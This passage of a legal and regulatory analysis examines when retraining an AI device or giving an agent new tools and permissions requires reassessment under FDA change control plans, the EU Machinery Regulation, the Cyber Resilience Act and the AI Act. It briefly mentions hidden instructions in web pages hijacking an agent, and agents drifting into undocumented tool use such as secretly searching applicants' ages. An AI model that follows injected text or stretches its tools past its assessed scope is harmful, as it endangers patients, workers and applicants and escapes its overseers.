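Under these rules alone, a company that wants to retrain a diagnostic model every few months might need a new submission each time. FDA first suggested a way to avoid this in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change that would normally need a new submission does not need one if it is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA has approved or cleared.

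### What goes into a change plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed recommendations for AI devices. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the newer version also covers when a modification still needs a submission, with a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

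The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the characteristics and performance the device should have afterwards. It specifies whether software or people will make the updates, how often they will happen, and whether every device gets the same update. FDA accepts in principle that a hospital's version may adapt to local conditions, if the plan explains which conditions justify a difference.

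The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer must fix the acceptance criteria for the evaluation in advance, and each change must be traceable to the tests that support it. The update procedures include how the manufacturer will inform users of the change and monitor the device afterwards.

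In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks.

FDA reviews the plan and the device together. If it cannot resolve its concerns about the plan, it may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Changing the plan later will generally require a new submission, so a manufacturer can't get a narrow plan authorised and then widen it on its own.

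Several kinds of change do not belong in a plan:

- The device must stay within its intended use, and generally also within its "indications for use", which describe the conditions and patients it is for. FDA allows limited exceptions, such as use with an additional device or component.
- Open-ended improvements are unsuitable. FDA recommends a limited number of modifications, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate.
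- The guidance does not cover plans for changes that would need no submission anyway.

An agreed change plan can include updates that the software makes automatically, though FDA considers these more complex and suggests clear limits on what they may alter.

If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal categories that make it unlawful to sell. FDA can seize such devices or ask a court for an injunction.

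### One change from plan to release

All the examples in the 2024 guidance are hypothetical, so they show FDA's reasoning rather than how real plans have performed. In one example, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the model on more data.

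Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer states in its plan that the new version must have significantly fewer false alarms. The plan also limits how far the new version's sensitivity, meaning the share of unstable patients it detects, may fall below that of the original device. FDA authorises the device and the plan.

The manufacturer then collects data as the protocol requires, retrains the model and tests it with the agreed methods. False alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling with the new performance figures, informs users, and records the change in its quality system. It can release the new version without another submission.

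Comparing each version with the original device prevents small losses in performance from adding up. Suppose that sensitivity starts at 90% and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity to 80%, whereas comparison with the original keeps it at 88% or above. Similarly, section 515C requires a competitor that uses a device with a plan as the comparison for its own 510(k) to compare its product with the version that FDA authorised before any planned changes. Once FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission, the competitor can use that version too.

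In a second scenario, the same manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can also predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged. To add the prediction to the device's indications for use, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions about the future. The model gained this ability as a side effect of retraining, and the figures tracked under the plan did not reflect it. A fixed set of tests could miss an agent's new abilities in the same way.

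FDA's other examples show how narrow a plan's coverage can be:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | More smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A thermographic camera, or a version for patients themselves |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for a specified group of patients with the agreed methods | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
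| Feeding tube checks on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and additional X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung in the same images |

The lung function needs a submission even though it performs as well as the feeding tube function, because accuracy on one task does not justify skipping the review of another. The ventilator example is also strict. The manufacturer had planned exactly this change, but it could not rely on the plan because it could not follow the agreed test method.

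FDA has also been working on wider use of these plans, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general among its top priorities. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a technical document on how agencies can adopt such plans, so other regulators may follow.

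### Which tools could go into a plan

FDA's examples work because the change is specific and the clinical task stays the same. The manufacturer knows what the software should detect and can run the old and new versions on cases with known answers. Some new agent tools can meet these conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital agent reads a patient's medication list and flags dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist reads each warning and decides what to do. The manufacturer tests every version of the agent on past cases in which specialists have marked the dangerous combinations.

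| Addition to the agent | Suitable for a plan? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Records system from another vendor, with the same medication data | Yes | The type of input is the same, and the old test cases still apply |
| Access to kidney function results | Probably | It is one specific input, and the manufacturer can add it to the test cases |
| Open web search | No | The results change constantly, so past tests don't show what the agent will read |
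| Messages to patients | No | Patients become users, as in the skin lesion example |
| Permission to cancel prescriptions | No | The tests measure warnings, not what happens after a cancellation |

The second records system corresponds to the additional smartphones. The plan need not name every product if it specifies the data a product must supply and the score the agent must then reach. FDA's statement that a plan may include limited new inputs, such as the patient's age, supports including kidney results.

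Web search is unsuited to an agreed change plan mainly because nobody controls the results. The manufacturer could make the tool testable by narrowing it, for instance by letting the agent search only a fixed edition of one drug reference book. The plan could then cover later editions, each of which would have to pass the same test before release. A general connector that accepts any tool is also unsuited to a plan, because there is no specific change to describe.

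An agent given new permissions can score just as well on its old task while doing something new. If one in ten of its warnings was wrong, the pharmacist might have ignored those. Once the agent can cancel prescriptions, each of those errors may leave a patient without a needed drug. The manufacturer could test for this, but it would be testing a different task, possibly with a different intended use, and that is grounds for a new submission.

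Some tools need no change plan. For example, giving the agent access to the pharmacists' calendar only to schedule its reports would probably affect safety too little to require a submission.

Combinations of tools are harder to deal with. A plan with ten optional tools has 45 possible pairs, and an agent may use more than two tools in one task. Testing each tool alone would not show what the agent does when one tool's result leads it to call another. FDA's preference for a limited number of changes therefore makes even more sense for agents than for the image analysis software in its examples.

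A plan also does little about effects outside the device. In CERRE's hospital example, a planned update to one program could still disrupt another that relied on it. The hospital's administrator also can't use a plan to add tools, because the manufacturer has to make each change under its own protocol and quality system. Many agents, by contrast, are sold so that customers can connect whatever they like.

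The recruitment agent poses a more basic problem, because a ranking of applicants has no agreed right answer. A later scan can confirm where a feeding tube was, but nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The software company could compare the agent's rankings with recruiters' past decisions, but this would reward the agent for repeating their mistakes. The company can still test narrower things, such as whether calendar access changes the ranking or whether groups of applicants fare differently after an update. A change plan limited to these tests could work for some tools. However, under the AI Act's exception for foreseen changes, the company would assess its own plan, whereas FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan.

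### FDA's questions about generative and agentic devices

FDA wrote its guidance on change plans mostly for earlier kinds of machine-learning devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Hall Render (2026), a US law firm, FDA sees these devices as different because they may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks, respond differently to similar prompts and change when someone updates the underlying model. Each of these differences makes it harder to test a change against one fixed task.

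*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA paper, is not even draft guidance. FDA states on the paper's page that it is not proposing any policy change and that the paper does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers. FDA took comments until 19 October 2026.

The most useful idea for agents is a way of grading risk on two scales. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes them. One scale is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, in four steps:

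- it informs without directing any action;
- it directs an action;
- it takes an action under a health professional's supervision;
- it acts fully autonomously.

The drug agent's manufacturer could use the second scale to classify a wider permission. A warning that tells the pharmacist to stop a drug directs an action. An agent that cancels the prescription under the pharmacist's supervision takes an action, and one that cancels it alone acts autonomously. The model and its accuracy could be the same in all three cases. A regulator could require a new review whenever a change moves a device up a step, but the paper describes the scales as a way to assess risk, not as a test for modifications.

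The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales and notes that such devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such devices run. Its support suggests that industry will not oppose grading by autonomy in principle.

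According to Arnold & Porter (2026), FDA also asks about agents, including their autonomous action over several steps and their use of external tools. FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to foundation models that other companies supply. One proposal is a voluntary file in which a model developer gives FDA confidential information about its model. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their submissions without seeing the information.

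FDA is considering evaluating devices before they go on sale in a way modelled on how doctors qualify, with standard tests of knowledge and safety followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as periodic retesting and clinicians' review of sample outputs. Lenz doubts that much will come of the second idea, because the agency has been reluctant to do this even where its guidance allows it.

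Monitoring would at least address drift in performance, which rules about changes miss. Under US quality system rules, as Lenz explains, a design change triggers renewed verification after release. A generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change, so nothing triggers a check. Lenz thinks change plans could help. In the paper, however, FDA acknowledges that outputs vary but does not explain how a manufacturer should set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. Without those criteria, a manufacturer cannot write a change plan's modification protocol.

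Some companies are waiting for answers before they enter the regulated market. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive, a trade news site. The head of UpDoc, which uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits, praised the paper and told the site that leadership from the FDA mattered most. In October 2026, US and British regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

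## Machinery and cybersecurity law: has the risk grown?

Under two other EU laws, a change needs a new assessment mainly if it adds danger. The Machinery Regulation deals with physical safety, such as the risk of a robot hitting someone, and can apply to an agent that controls a machine. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks on software and connected devices. It can apply when a company sells an agent as software to install, or builds one into a connected device.

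### The machinery test

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under its Article 3(16), a change to a machine is a substantial modification only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine's first supply or use.
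2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It makes certain new protective measures necessary.

Connecting a tool to an agent that controls a machine is a digital change. Only the manufacturer's planning, not the customer's, can exempt it from counting as a substantial modification. According to the European Union's recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also address software updates that it foresees when it supplies the machine.

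A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. If a new tool makes a packing robot slower or more wasteful but no more dangerous, the change is not substantial.

Two kinds of protective measure count. The first is a guard or protective device that requires a change to the machine's existing safety control system. A guard is a physical barrier, while a protective device reduces risk in another way, such as a light beam that stops a press when a hand interrupts it. The second is an additional measure to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. A change that increases risk but needs neither kind of measure is not a substantial modification.

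The test depends on what the change makes necessary, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving out a safety device that the machine now needs. The recital is looser than the article, referring only to "new significant protective measures". It also excludes repairs and maintenance that do not affect compliance.

### A warehouse robot with a new speed tool

In a hypothetical warehouse, mobile robots carry shelves along aisles where people also walk. A planning agent assigns shelves to robots and chooses their routes. Each robot is limited to 1 metre per second and brakes when its laser scanner detects someone within 1.5 metres. The warehouse company then gives the agent a tool to change the speed limit, so that the robots can catch up when orders pile up. The robots' manufacturer had not planned for this.

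Suppose a robot can detect a person 1.5 metres away, takes half a second to react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At its original top speed of 1 metre per second, it stops after 1 metre, before reaching the person. If its top speed is raised to 2 metres per second, it would need 3 metres to stop and would hit the person at about 1.7 metres per second. The change makes an existing hazard, collision, more likely and more severe.

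Whether the change is a substantial modification now depends on what would make the robots safe again:

| What the robots need | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the safety control system blocks any limit above 1 metre per second | No, the risk has not grown |
| A second scanner that sees further and has to be wired into the safety control system | Yes |
| A longer range for the existing scanner, set in its software | Unclear, because the control system changes but nobody adds a device |
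| A plain fence between people and robots | Probably not, because the control system stays the same |
| A wider base, so that robots do not tip over on bends | Yes, this is a measure for stability |
| Only warning signs and staff training | No, even though the risk has grown |

The company cannot choose signs just because they are cheapest, and signs are not enough if a scanner is necessary. Under the Regulation's safety principles, designers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design itself, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the risks that remain.

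If a robot complies with the Regulation, the agent should rarely be able to raise the robot's speed to a dangerous level. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. The control system must prevent operators, and the machine itself, from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Connecting another device must not create such a situation either. If the agent can still make the robot move dangerously fast, the manufacturer has probably designed the robot badly or someone has bypassed its protection.

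The manufacturer therefore has a good reason to put the speed limit in the safety control system and not just in the agent's instructions. Doing so also lets it add tools later with less risk that they count as a substantial modification.

### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the machine's manufacturer. If the warehouse company's speed tool makes a second scanner necessary, the company must draw up technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the robots comply. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

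The company can assess the robots itself if they fall outside the categories in the Regulation's Annex I. An outside body must take part in the assessment for categories in Part A of that annex. The same applies to categories in Part B, unless the robots follow standards or official specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

The duty can be limited to part of an installation. Robots, conveyor belts and packing machines may form an "assembly of machinery" if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. If the company's risk assessment shows that the speed tool affects only the robots' safety, the company becomes the manufacturer of the robots alone and does not have to repeat tests on the conveyor belts.

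It may be hard to show that a change affects only some of the machines when one agent directs them all. Faster robots could reach the packing station before a worker has stepped back, which would affect the station too. The original manufacturer also has to assess interactions between machines, so the company may be able to start from the manufacturer's risk assessment.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's obligations if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected". A dealer who connects the speed tool before selling the robots could become the manufacturer even if no new scanner is needed, whereas a warehouse that makes the same connection for itself would not.

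### Which definition governs an agent in a machine

Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied directly to some AI in machines. A manufacturer would then have had to apply both Article 3(23) of the AI Act and Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlaps between the two laws.

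*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide that reproduces the amendments, explains that the AI Act now applies to these machines only to the limited extent set out in its Article 2(2). The Commission must adopt delegated acts, detailed rules it makes under powers granted by lawmakers, to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

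The Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's definition of substantial modification or its Article 43(4), which requires a new assessment after such a change. The Commission's new power covers only the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, so it cannot use that power to rewrite that regulation's own definition in Article 3(16). The machinery definition therefore determines when a change requires a new assessment for an agent that is high-risk because of its safety role in a machine.

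This leaves a gap for changes that affect an AI requirement without making a machine more dangerous in the short term. If the manufacturer replaces the planning agent's model and the new version keeps less complete records of its decisions, the change affects compliance with the record-keeping requirement. That could be a substantial modification under Article 3(23), but under Article 3(16) it is one only if the risk of injury grows and the robot needs a new protective measure.

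The delegated acts could narrow the gap. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect its Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. They could therefore require a manufacturer to check and record such a change even when it needs no new conformity assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, concludes that the move's effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

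The UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects the new AI requirements to apply to relatively few current products. Its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), which concerns the rules in Northern Ireland, describes two conditions. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it protects people or property or that its failure could endanger health and safety. The machine must also belong to a category that requires an outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid one by following standards.

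A new tool can change whether an agent meets the first condition. According to the department, AI used only for automation or better performance is not high-risk, so an agent that only plans efficient routes would not qualify. If the agent can also raise the robot's speed limits, its failure could injure someone, and it could then count as a safety component. It would still not be high-risk unless the robot belonged to one of the listed categories.

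The move to Section B affects only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. If the planning agent also evaluated warehouse workers' performance, that use could be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, and Article 3(23) would still govern changes to it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's test

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a product is first supplied, that affects its compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

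The wording is close to the AI Act's, but the exception for foreseen changes is in Recital 39, not in the article itself. According to the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, a change is substantial under the recital when it alters the level of cybersecurity risk in a way the manufacturer did not consider in its risk assessment.

The Act covers only some agents. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software must reach the user, for example as a download, to count as a product. Software that people only access remotely is usually outside the Act. A coding agent installed on a laptop is therefore probably covered, while a recruitment agent used only through a browser probably isn't.

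Remote software can still be part of a product. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a commentary by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, the software must process data at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have developed it or been responsible for its development. If the robots' manufacturer runs its own planning agent in the cloud and the robots cannot plan routes without it, the agent is part of the robot for this purpose.

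The Commission published its final guidance, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it contains 67 practical examples and is not binding. Manufacturers can ask four questions about a software update:

- Does it introduce new threat vectors, meaning new routes for an attack, such as an interface, a communication channel or a dependency on outside software?
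- Does it enable new attack scenarios, such as a new way to gain access or misuse data?
- Does it make a known attack more or less likely, for example by exposing the product to more people?
- Does it change the harm that a known attack could do?

Under the European Commission's draft, a manufacturer that answers yes to any of these questions should reassess the risks and determine whether the product still meets the requirements. A yes does not automatically make the change substantial, because the original risk assessment may already cover it. If every answer is no and the original assumptions still hold, the change is probably not substantial.

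When an agent gets a new tool, the answer to the threat-vector question will nearly always be yes, because connecting the tool creates an interface or a dependency. A web search tool also enables a new kind of attack, since someone can hide instructions in a web page and the model may follow them. A wider permission may open no new route for an attacker, but it can increase the harm an attack does. For example, if an agent can change the robots' speed settings instead of only reading them, an attacker who takes it over could cause a collision rather than just learn the settings.

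### Examples close to connecting a tool

None of the examples in the published draft is about an agent gaining a tool, but several are close:

| Change to the product | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard that displayed data from machines can now adjust and restart them | Yes | Its purpose has moved from monitoring to control |
| A monitoring system's disabled control functions are switched on | No | The manufacturer had already assessed them and their safeguards |
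| An app gets a "remember me" login | Yes | Attackers could steal the stored login tokens, and nobody had assessed this |
| Software can export detailed logs, which it stores unencrypted | Yes | Sensitive data could leak |

Commentary on the final guidance confirms two of these outcomes. SKW Schwarz's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the dashboard example, and Star, a technology consultancy, describes the login example. The dashboard example is the closest match for an agent that could only read and is then allowed to write. It can support a strict approach to agents that gain control over other devices, but it involves a change in the whole product's purpose, and not every write permission causes such a change.

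The control functions show the importance of the original risk assessment. The monitoring system ends up with the same kind of control as the dashboard, but its manufacturer had already assessed the risks of automated control and planned an operator override and fail-safe states. A robot manufacturer could do the same for a speed tool by assessing it with a fixed upper limit and supplying it switched off.

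The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, commenting on the draft, gave adding remote connectivity as an example of a substantial modification. The example is the firm's own, but it follows from the Commission's questions. If the robots' agent could previously receive commands only inside the warehouse and can now receive them over the internet, many more people can try to attack it. The change would still not be substantial if the manufacturer had already assessed remote access and built in the necessary protection.

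The number of lines of code changed does not matter much. Connecting the speed tool might be a substantial modification even if it takes only a few lines, while a complete rewrite of the route planner might not be one. Schutzwerk recommends checking before each release which interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments and dependencies have changed. Checking privileges is particularly useful for agents, because their permissions can widen without any change to the interfaces.

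### When a security update is itself substantial

Security updates, such as fixing a flaw in how software checks its input, usually do not count as substantial modifications because they reduce risk. The final guidance, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, extends this even to updates with "significant technical changes", as long as the intended purpose stays the same and no new cybersecurity risks appear.

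An update can solve one security problem and create another. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a program that encrypts files on the user's device, so it removes local encryption and requires users to upload their files to its remote service. This update is substantial because the program has become a different kind of product. In another example, the manufacturer replaces a weak encryption method with one that depends on another company to manage the keys. The product's purpose stays the same, but the original risk assessment did not cover this dependence on an outside service.

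The Commission amended this part of the final guidance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a security update may count as a substantial modification if it materially changes the product's boundaries or dependencies in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, for example by altering data flows or adding an externally accessible interface.

An update meant to block hidden instructions could also create new risks. Suppose the manufacturer of an installed office agent starts sending every email and web page the agent reads to another company's scanning service. The scanner may catch many attacks, but it also receives confidential emails and could itself be attacked. Unless the manufacturer had assessed this arrangement, the update could well be a substantial modification. A filter that runs on the user's computer would be easier to justify as an ordinary security update.

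### Who takes on the cybersecurity duties

A substantially modified product counts as newly supplied, so it needs a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer can reuse tests that the modification does not affect, as under the Blue Guide. Even if a change is not substantial, the manufacturer must keep the risk assessment and technical documentation up to date.

According to the European Commission's draft, Article 22 also makes someone other than the original manufacturer responsible if they substantially modify a product and then make it available on the market. A company that connects a tool to an installed agent and uses the result only internally does not seem to meet this condition. That is more lenient than the AI Act and machinery law, under which a business can take on the full duties by modifying a system or machine for its own use.

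Addleshaw Goddard explains that if someone else's modification does not affect the security of the whole product, that person's duties cover only the modified part. A company that adds its own speed tool to the robots it sells might therefore have to assess only the tool and its connection. However, this limit would not apply if an attacker could use the tool to take over the robot's whole control system.

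According to SKW Schwarz, the final guidance also treats software packages with different functions as potentially separate products. This addresses the case of two customers who have the same agent with different tools more clearly than the AI Act does. If a manufacturer sells an installed agent both with and without email access, its assessment of one version may not cover the other.

### The same connection under three tests

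The three tests can produce different results for the same robot. The table below assumes that the manufacturer adds the tool through an update after first supplying the robot and, unless stated otherwise, had not planned it. The last column shows what Article 3(23) would probably require if it still governed safety-related AI in machines.

| New connection | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's test |
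|---|---|---|---|
| Sends speed data to an outside analysis service | No | Probably, because of the new data flow and dependency | Possibly, if cybersecurity is affected |
| Changes speeds only within the assessed limit | No | Possibly, because an attacker could slow all the robots | Possibly, because the agent has more autonomy |
| Raises the limit, so a new scanner is necessary | Yes | Probably, because an attack could now injure people | Probably |
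| Raises the limit, but signs and training are enough | No | Probably, for the same reason | Probably |
| Raises the limit, as the manufacturer assessed in advance | No | No | No |

The machinery test is the narrowest and the easiest to apply, because engineers can determine whether a robot needs another scanner. It is poorly suited to harm unrelated to physical safety. None of the seven changes to the recruitment agent would meet it, since a guard or a wider base would not protect an applicant from being wrongly rejected.

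The cybersecurity test covers many more connections, but it can miss changes that matter under the AI Act. Suppose an installed recruitment agent gets access to a new set of staff records through a database connection that the manufacturer has already secured and assessed. The data might make the agent's rankings less fair without making an attack easier or more harmful. If the agent's intended purpose stayed the same, the change would probably not be a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, although it could affect compliance with the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

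Providers may still cite the cybersecurity guidance and the Blue Guide to argue that a change affects compliance with the AI Act only if it alters risk. The Commission has interpreted similar wording in the Cyber Resilience Act largely in terms of new or increased risk. However, Recital 128 of the AI Act does not refer directly to the level of risk, as a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act does. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated that future guidance may address how the two Acts fit together.

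## Recording the baseline and declaring changes in advance

Each of these tests compares a changed product with the version the provider or manufacturer assessed. An engineer can reconstruct the assessed version of a robot from drawings and a parts list, but an agent's behaviour depends on settings in several places, and customers can alter some of them. If the provider did not record those settings at the time of the assessment, it may be unable to tell a year later what has changed.

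### What the record has to hold

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what a system's technical documentation must contain, but it has no separate list for agents. A usable record of the recruitment agent could look like this:

| Item | What to record | Baseline of the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | One dated version, not "latest" |
| Instructions | The full text that the model receives | Ranking criteria for entry-level retail jobs |
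| Tools | Name, version, owner and description of each | Applicant database only |
| Permissions | Data, actions and limits, and what enforces them | Read access to one vacancy, enforced by the surrounding software |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between tasks | Nothing after the vacancy closes |
| Approval points | Actions that wait for a person | None, because recruiters send all messages themselves |
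| Test results | Scores, test data and normal variation between runs | Rankings of 400 test applications, with results by group |

Tool descriptions matter because the model uses them to choose which tool to call. If someone changes "searches applications" to "searches applications whenever information is missing", the agent may use the tool far more often, even though the tool and its permissions are the same.

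Nannini and colleagues recommend saving, at set intervals, versioned snapshots of the agent's tool list, its memory and the rules that govern its actions. The provider should also be able to replay earlier tasks. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so without replays the provider cannot tell whether an odd ranking is normal variation or a lasting change.

Even a complete record doesn't make behaviour repeatable. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, points out that two identical configurations can behave differently if a supplier alters the model it hosts or a tool returns different data. To repeat a result, the provider also needs a fixed model version and the stored tool responses. Running the same test prompts regularly can reveal changes the supplier hasn't announced.

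Memory is the hardest item to archive, because it may contain applicants' personal data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority expects agents to keep separate memories for different users and purposes, with strict retention periods and a way to erase a person's data. A provider that stored every snapshot for years would have trouble meeting those conditions. The simplest solution is for the recruitment agent to start each vacancy with an empty memory, which leaves little to archive and gives every vacancy the same starting point.

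The provider has to keep the record going after it first supplies the system. Point 6 of Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes the provider makes during the system's lifetime, and some of these will not be substantial. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this point into questions for providers, such as how they distinguish relevant changes from minor ones and how each relevant change affects compliance with Section 2. It suggests noting the date, the person responsible and the justification. For an agent, the record should include permission changes, which administrators may not think of as changes to the product.

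### What Article 43(4) exempts

The second subparagraph of Article 43(4) is the Act's explicit rule on pre-declared changes, and it covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their first supply or use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

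Adding a tool does not fit the exemption for continued learning well. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". When an administrator connects a calendar, nothing adapts automatically, and the agent gains a new function instead of carrying out an existing one differently. A provider that plans to add a tool therefore has to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

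The definition applies to all AI systems, so foreseen changes fall outside it whether or not the system learns. An authority could object that this makes the exemption for learning systems pointless, and that perhaps lawmakers wanted only those systems to benefit from advance declaration. But a provider that plans to add a calendar knows the change itself, while the provider of a learning system can foresee only the limits within which the system will adjust itself. The exemption is still useful because it confirms that declaring those limits can be enough.

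The better reading is that planned tool additions can avoid a new assessment, though this is less certain than it is for changes covered by Article 43(4). The definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A careful provider would describe each tool as thoroughly as point 2(f) requires, especially since that point is not limited to learning systems.

Some agents alter themselves. An agent might rewrite its own instructions after each batch of work, or choose a new tool from a library and install it. This could count as continued learning even if the model's weights never change, because the recital refers to how the system carries out its functions. The provider would still have to determine the changes in advance, which it can hardly do if the agent may install anything it finds on the internet.

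### Catalogues, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change during use, and draw a different legal result for each:

| What happens | Legal result, according to Nannini and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses from a documented tool catalogue, uses information from the current session or retrieves documents | Not a substantial modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour and assessed its risks |
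| The agent continues to learn, for example by updating the model's internal values from user interactions | A candidate for substantial modification, if the initial assessment did not cover it |
| The agent's behaviour drifts in ways that the provider cannot detect or describe | The provider cannot show compliance, so it cannot place a high-risk agent on the EU market |

The result for catalogues is convincing, because an agent assessed with a database and a calendar does not become a different system each time it picks one of them. However, this applies only to choices among tools that the provider's assessment covered. Adding a tool later changes the catalogue itself, and the provider has to have foreseen that change as well.

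Even a short catalogue can allow almost anything. A code interpreter is a single entry, but an agent with internet access could use it to write its own search tool or email client. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. For such a tool, the record needs to include what the code can reach.

Their examples of drift include an agent that discovers unexpected ways to use its tools, one whose stored memories gradually change how it works, and one that combines tools to do tasks outside its documented use. In their view, the deepest tension in the current rules is that under product law a modification is expected to be a distinct event, such as a software update, while an agent can change continuously. The provider may therefore have no specific date on which to check whether a new assessment is due.

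### Can a drifting agent comply?

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, and until 2 December 2027 they do not stop a company from selling a recruitment agent with untraceable drift. Nannini and colleagues were therefore premature in April 2026 when they called their conclusion the current legal position on the ground that the requirements were "already binding".

Much of the argument holds from that date. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. An agent that keeps no usable record of its tool calls or its memory would fail this requirement, whether or not its behaviour had drifted. Its provider would also struggle to carry out the post-market monitoring that Article 72 requires.

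The conclusion is less convincing for agents whose drift the provider can measure but not explain. Suppose the software company runs the same 400 test applications through its agent 20 times at the baseline. The agent shortlists between 46% and 54% of the suitable applicants returning to work after a long break, depending on the run. Six months later, it shortlists about 38% of them in every run. The company may not know the cause, but it knows the behaviour has changed and can suspend the agent while it investigates.

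Repeated tests can miss some behaviour. If the agent started looking up applicants' ages through a web search, its shortlists for the test applications might stay the same because those applicants are invented. The log of tool calls would show the searches. A provider that combines regular tests with such a log can reasonably argue that its agent's drift is traceable.

Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that compliance requires infrastructure that assigns a level of oversight to every proposed action and records the responsible person's decision. Such records would be good evidence for an agent that can reject applicants. But Article 14 requires oversight commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and that doesn't seem to require a separate record of human authority for every database search.

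It is also uncertain whether drift is a "change to an AI system" under Article 3(23). If the agent accumulates new memories, its stored state has changed. If it finds a new use for the tools it already had, someone could argue that the assessed system was always capable of this and nobody has modified it. The provider gains little from that argument, because the agent must meet the accuracy, robustness and oversight requirements throughout its life. If drift makes the agent non-compliant, the provider has to correct the agent even without a substantial modification.

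### Changes that leave the system legally the same

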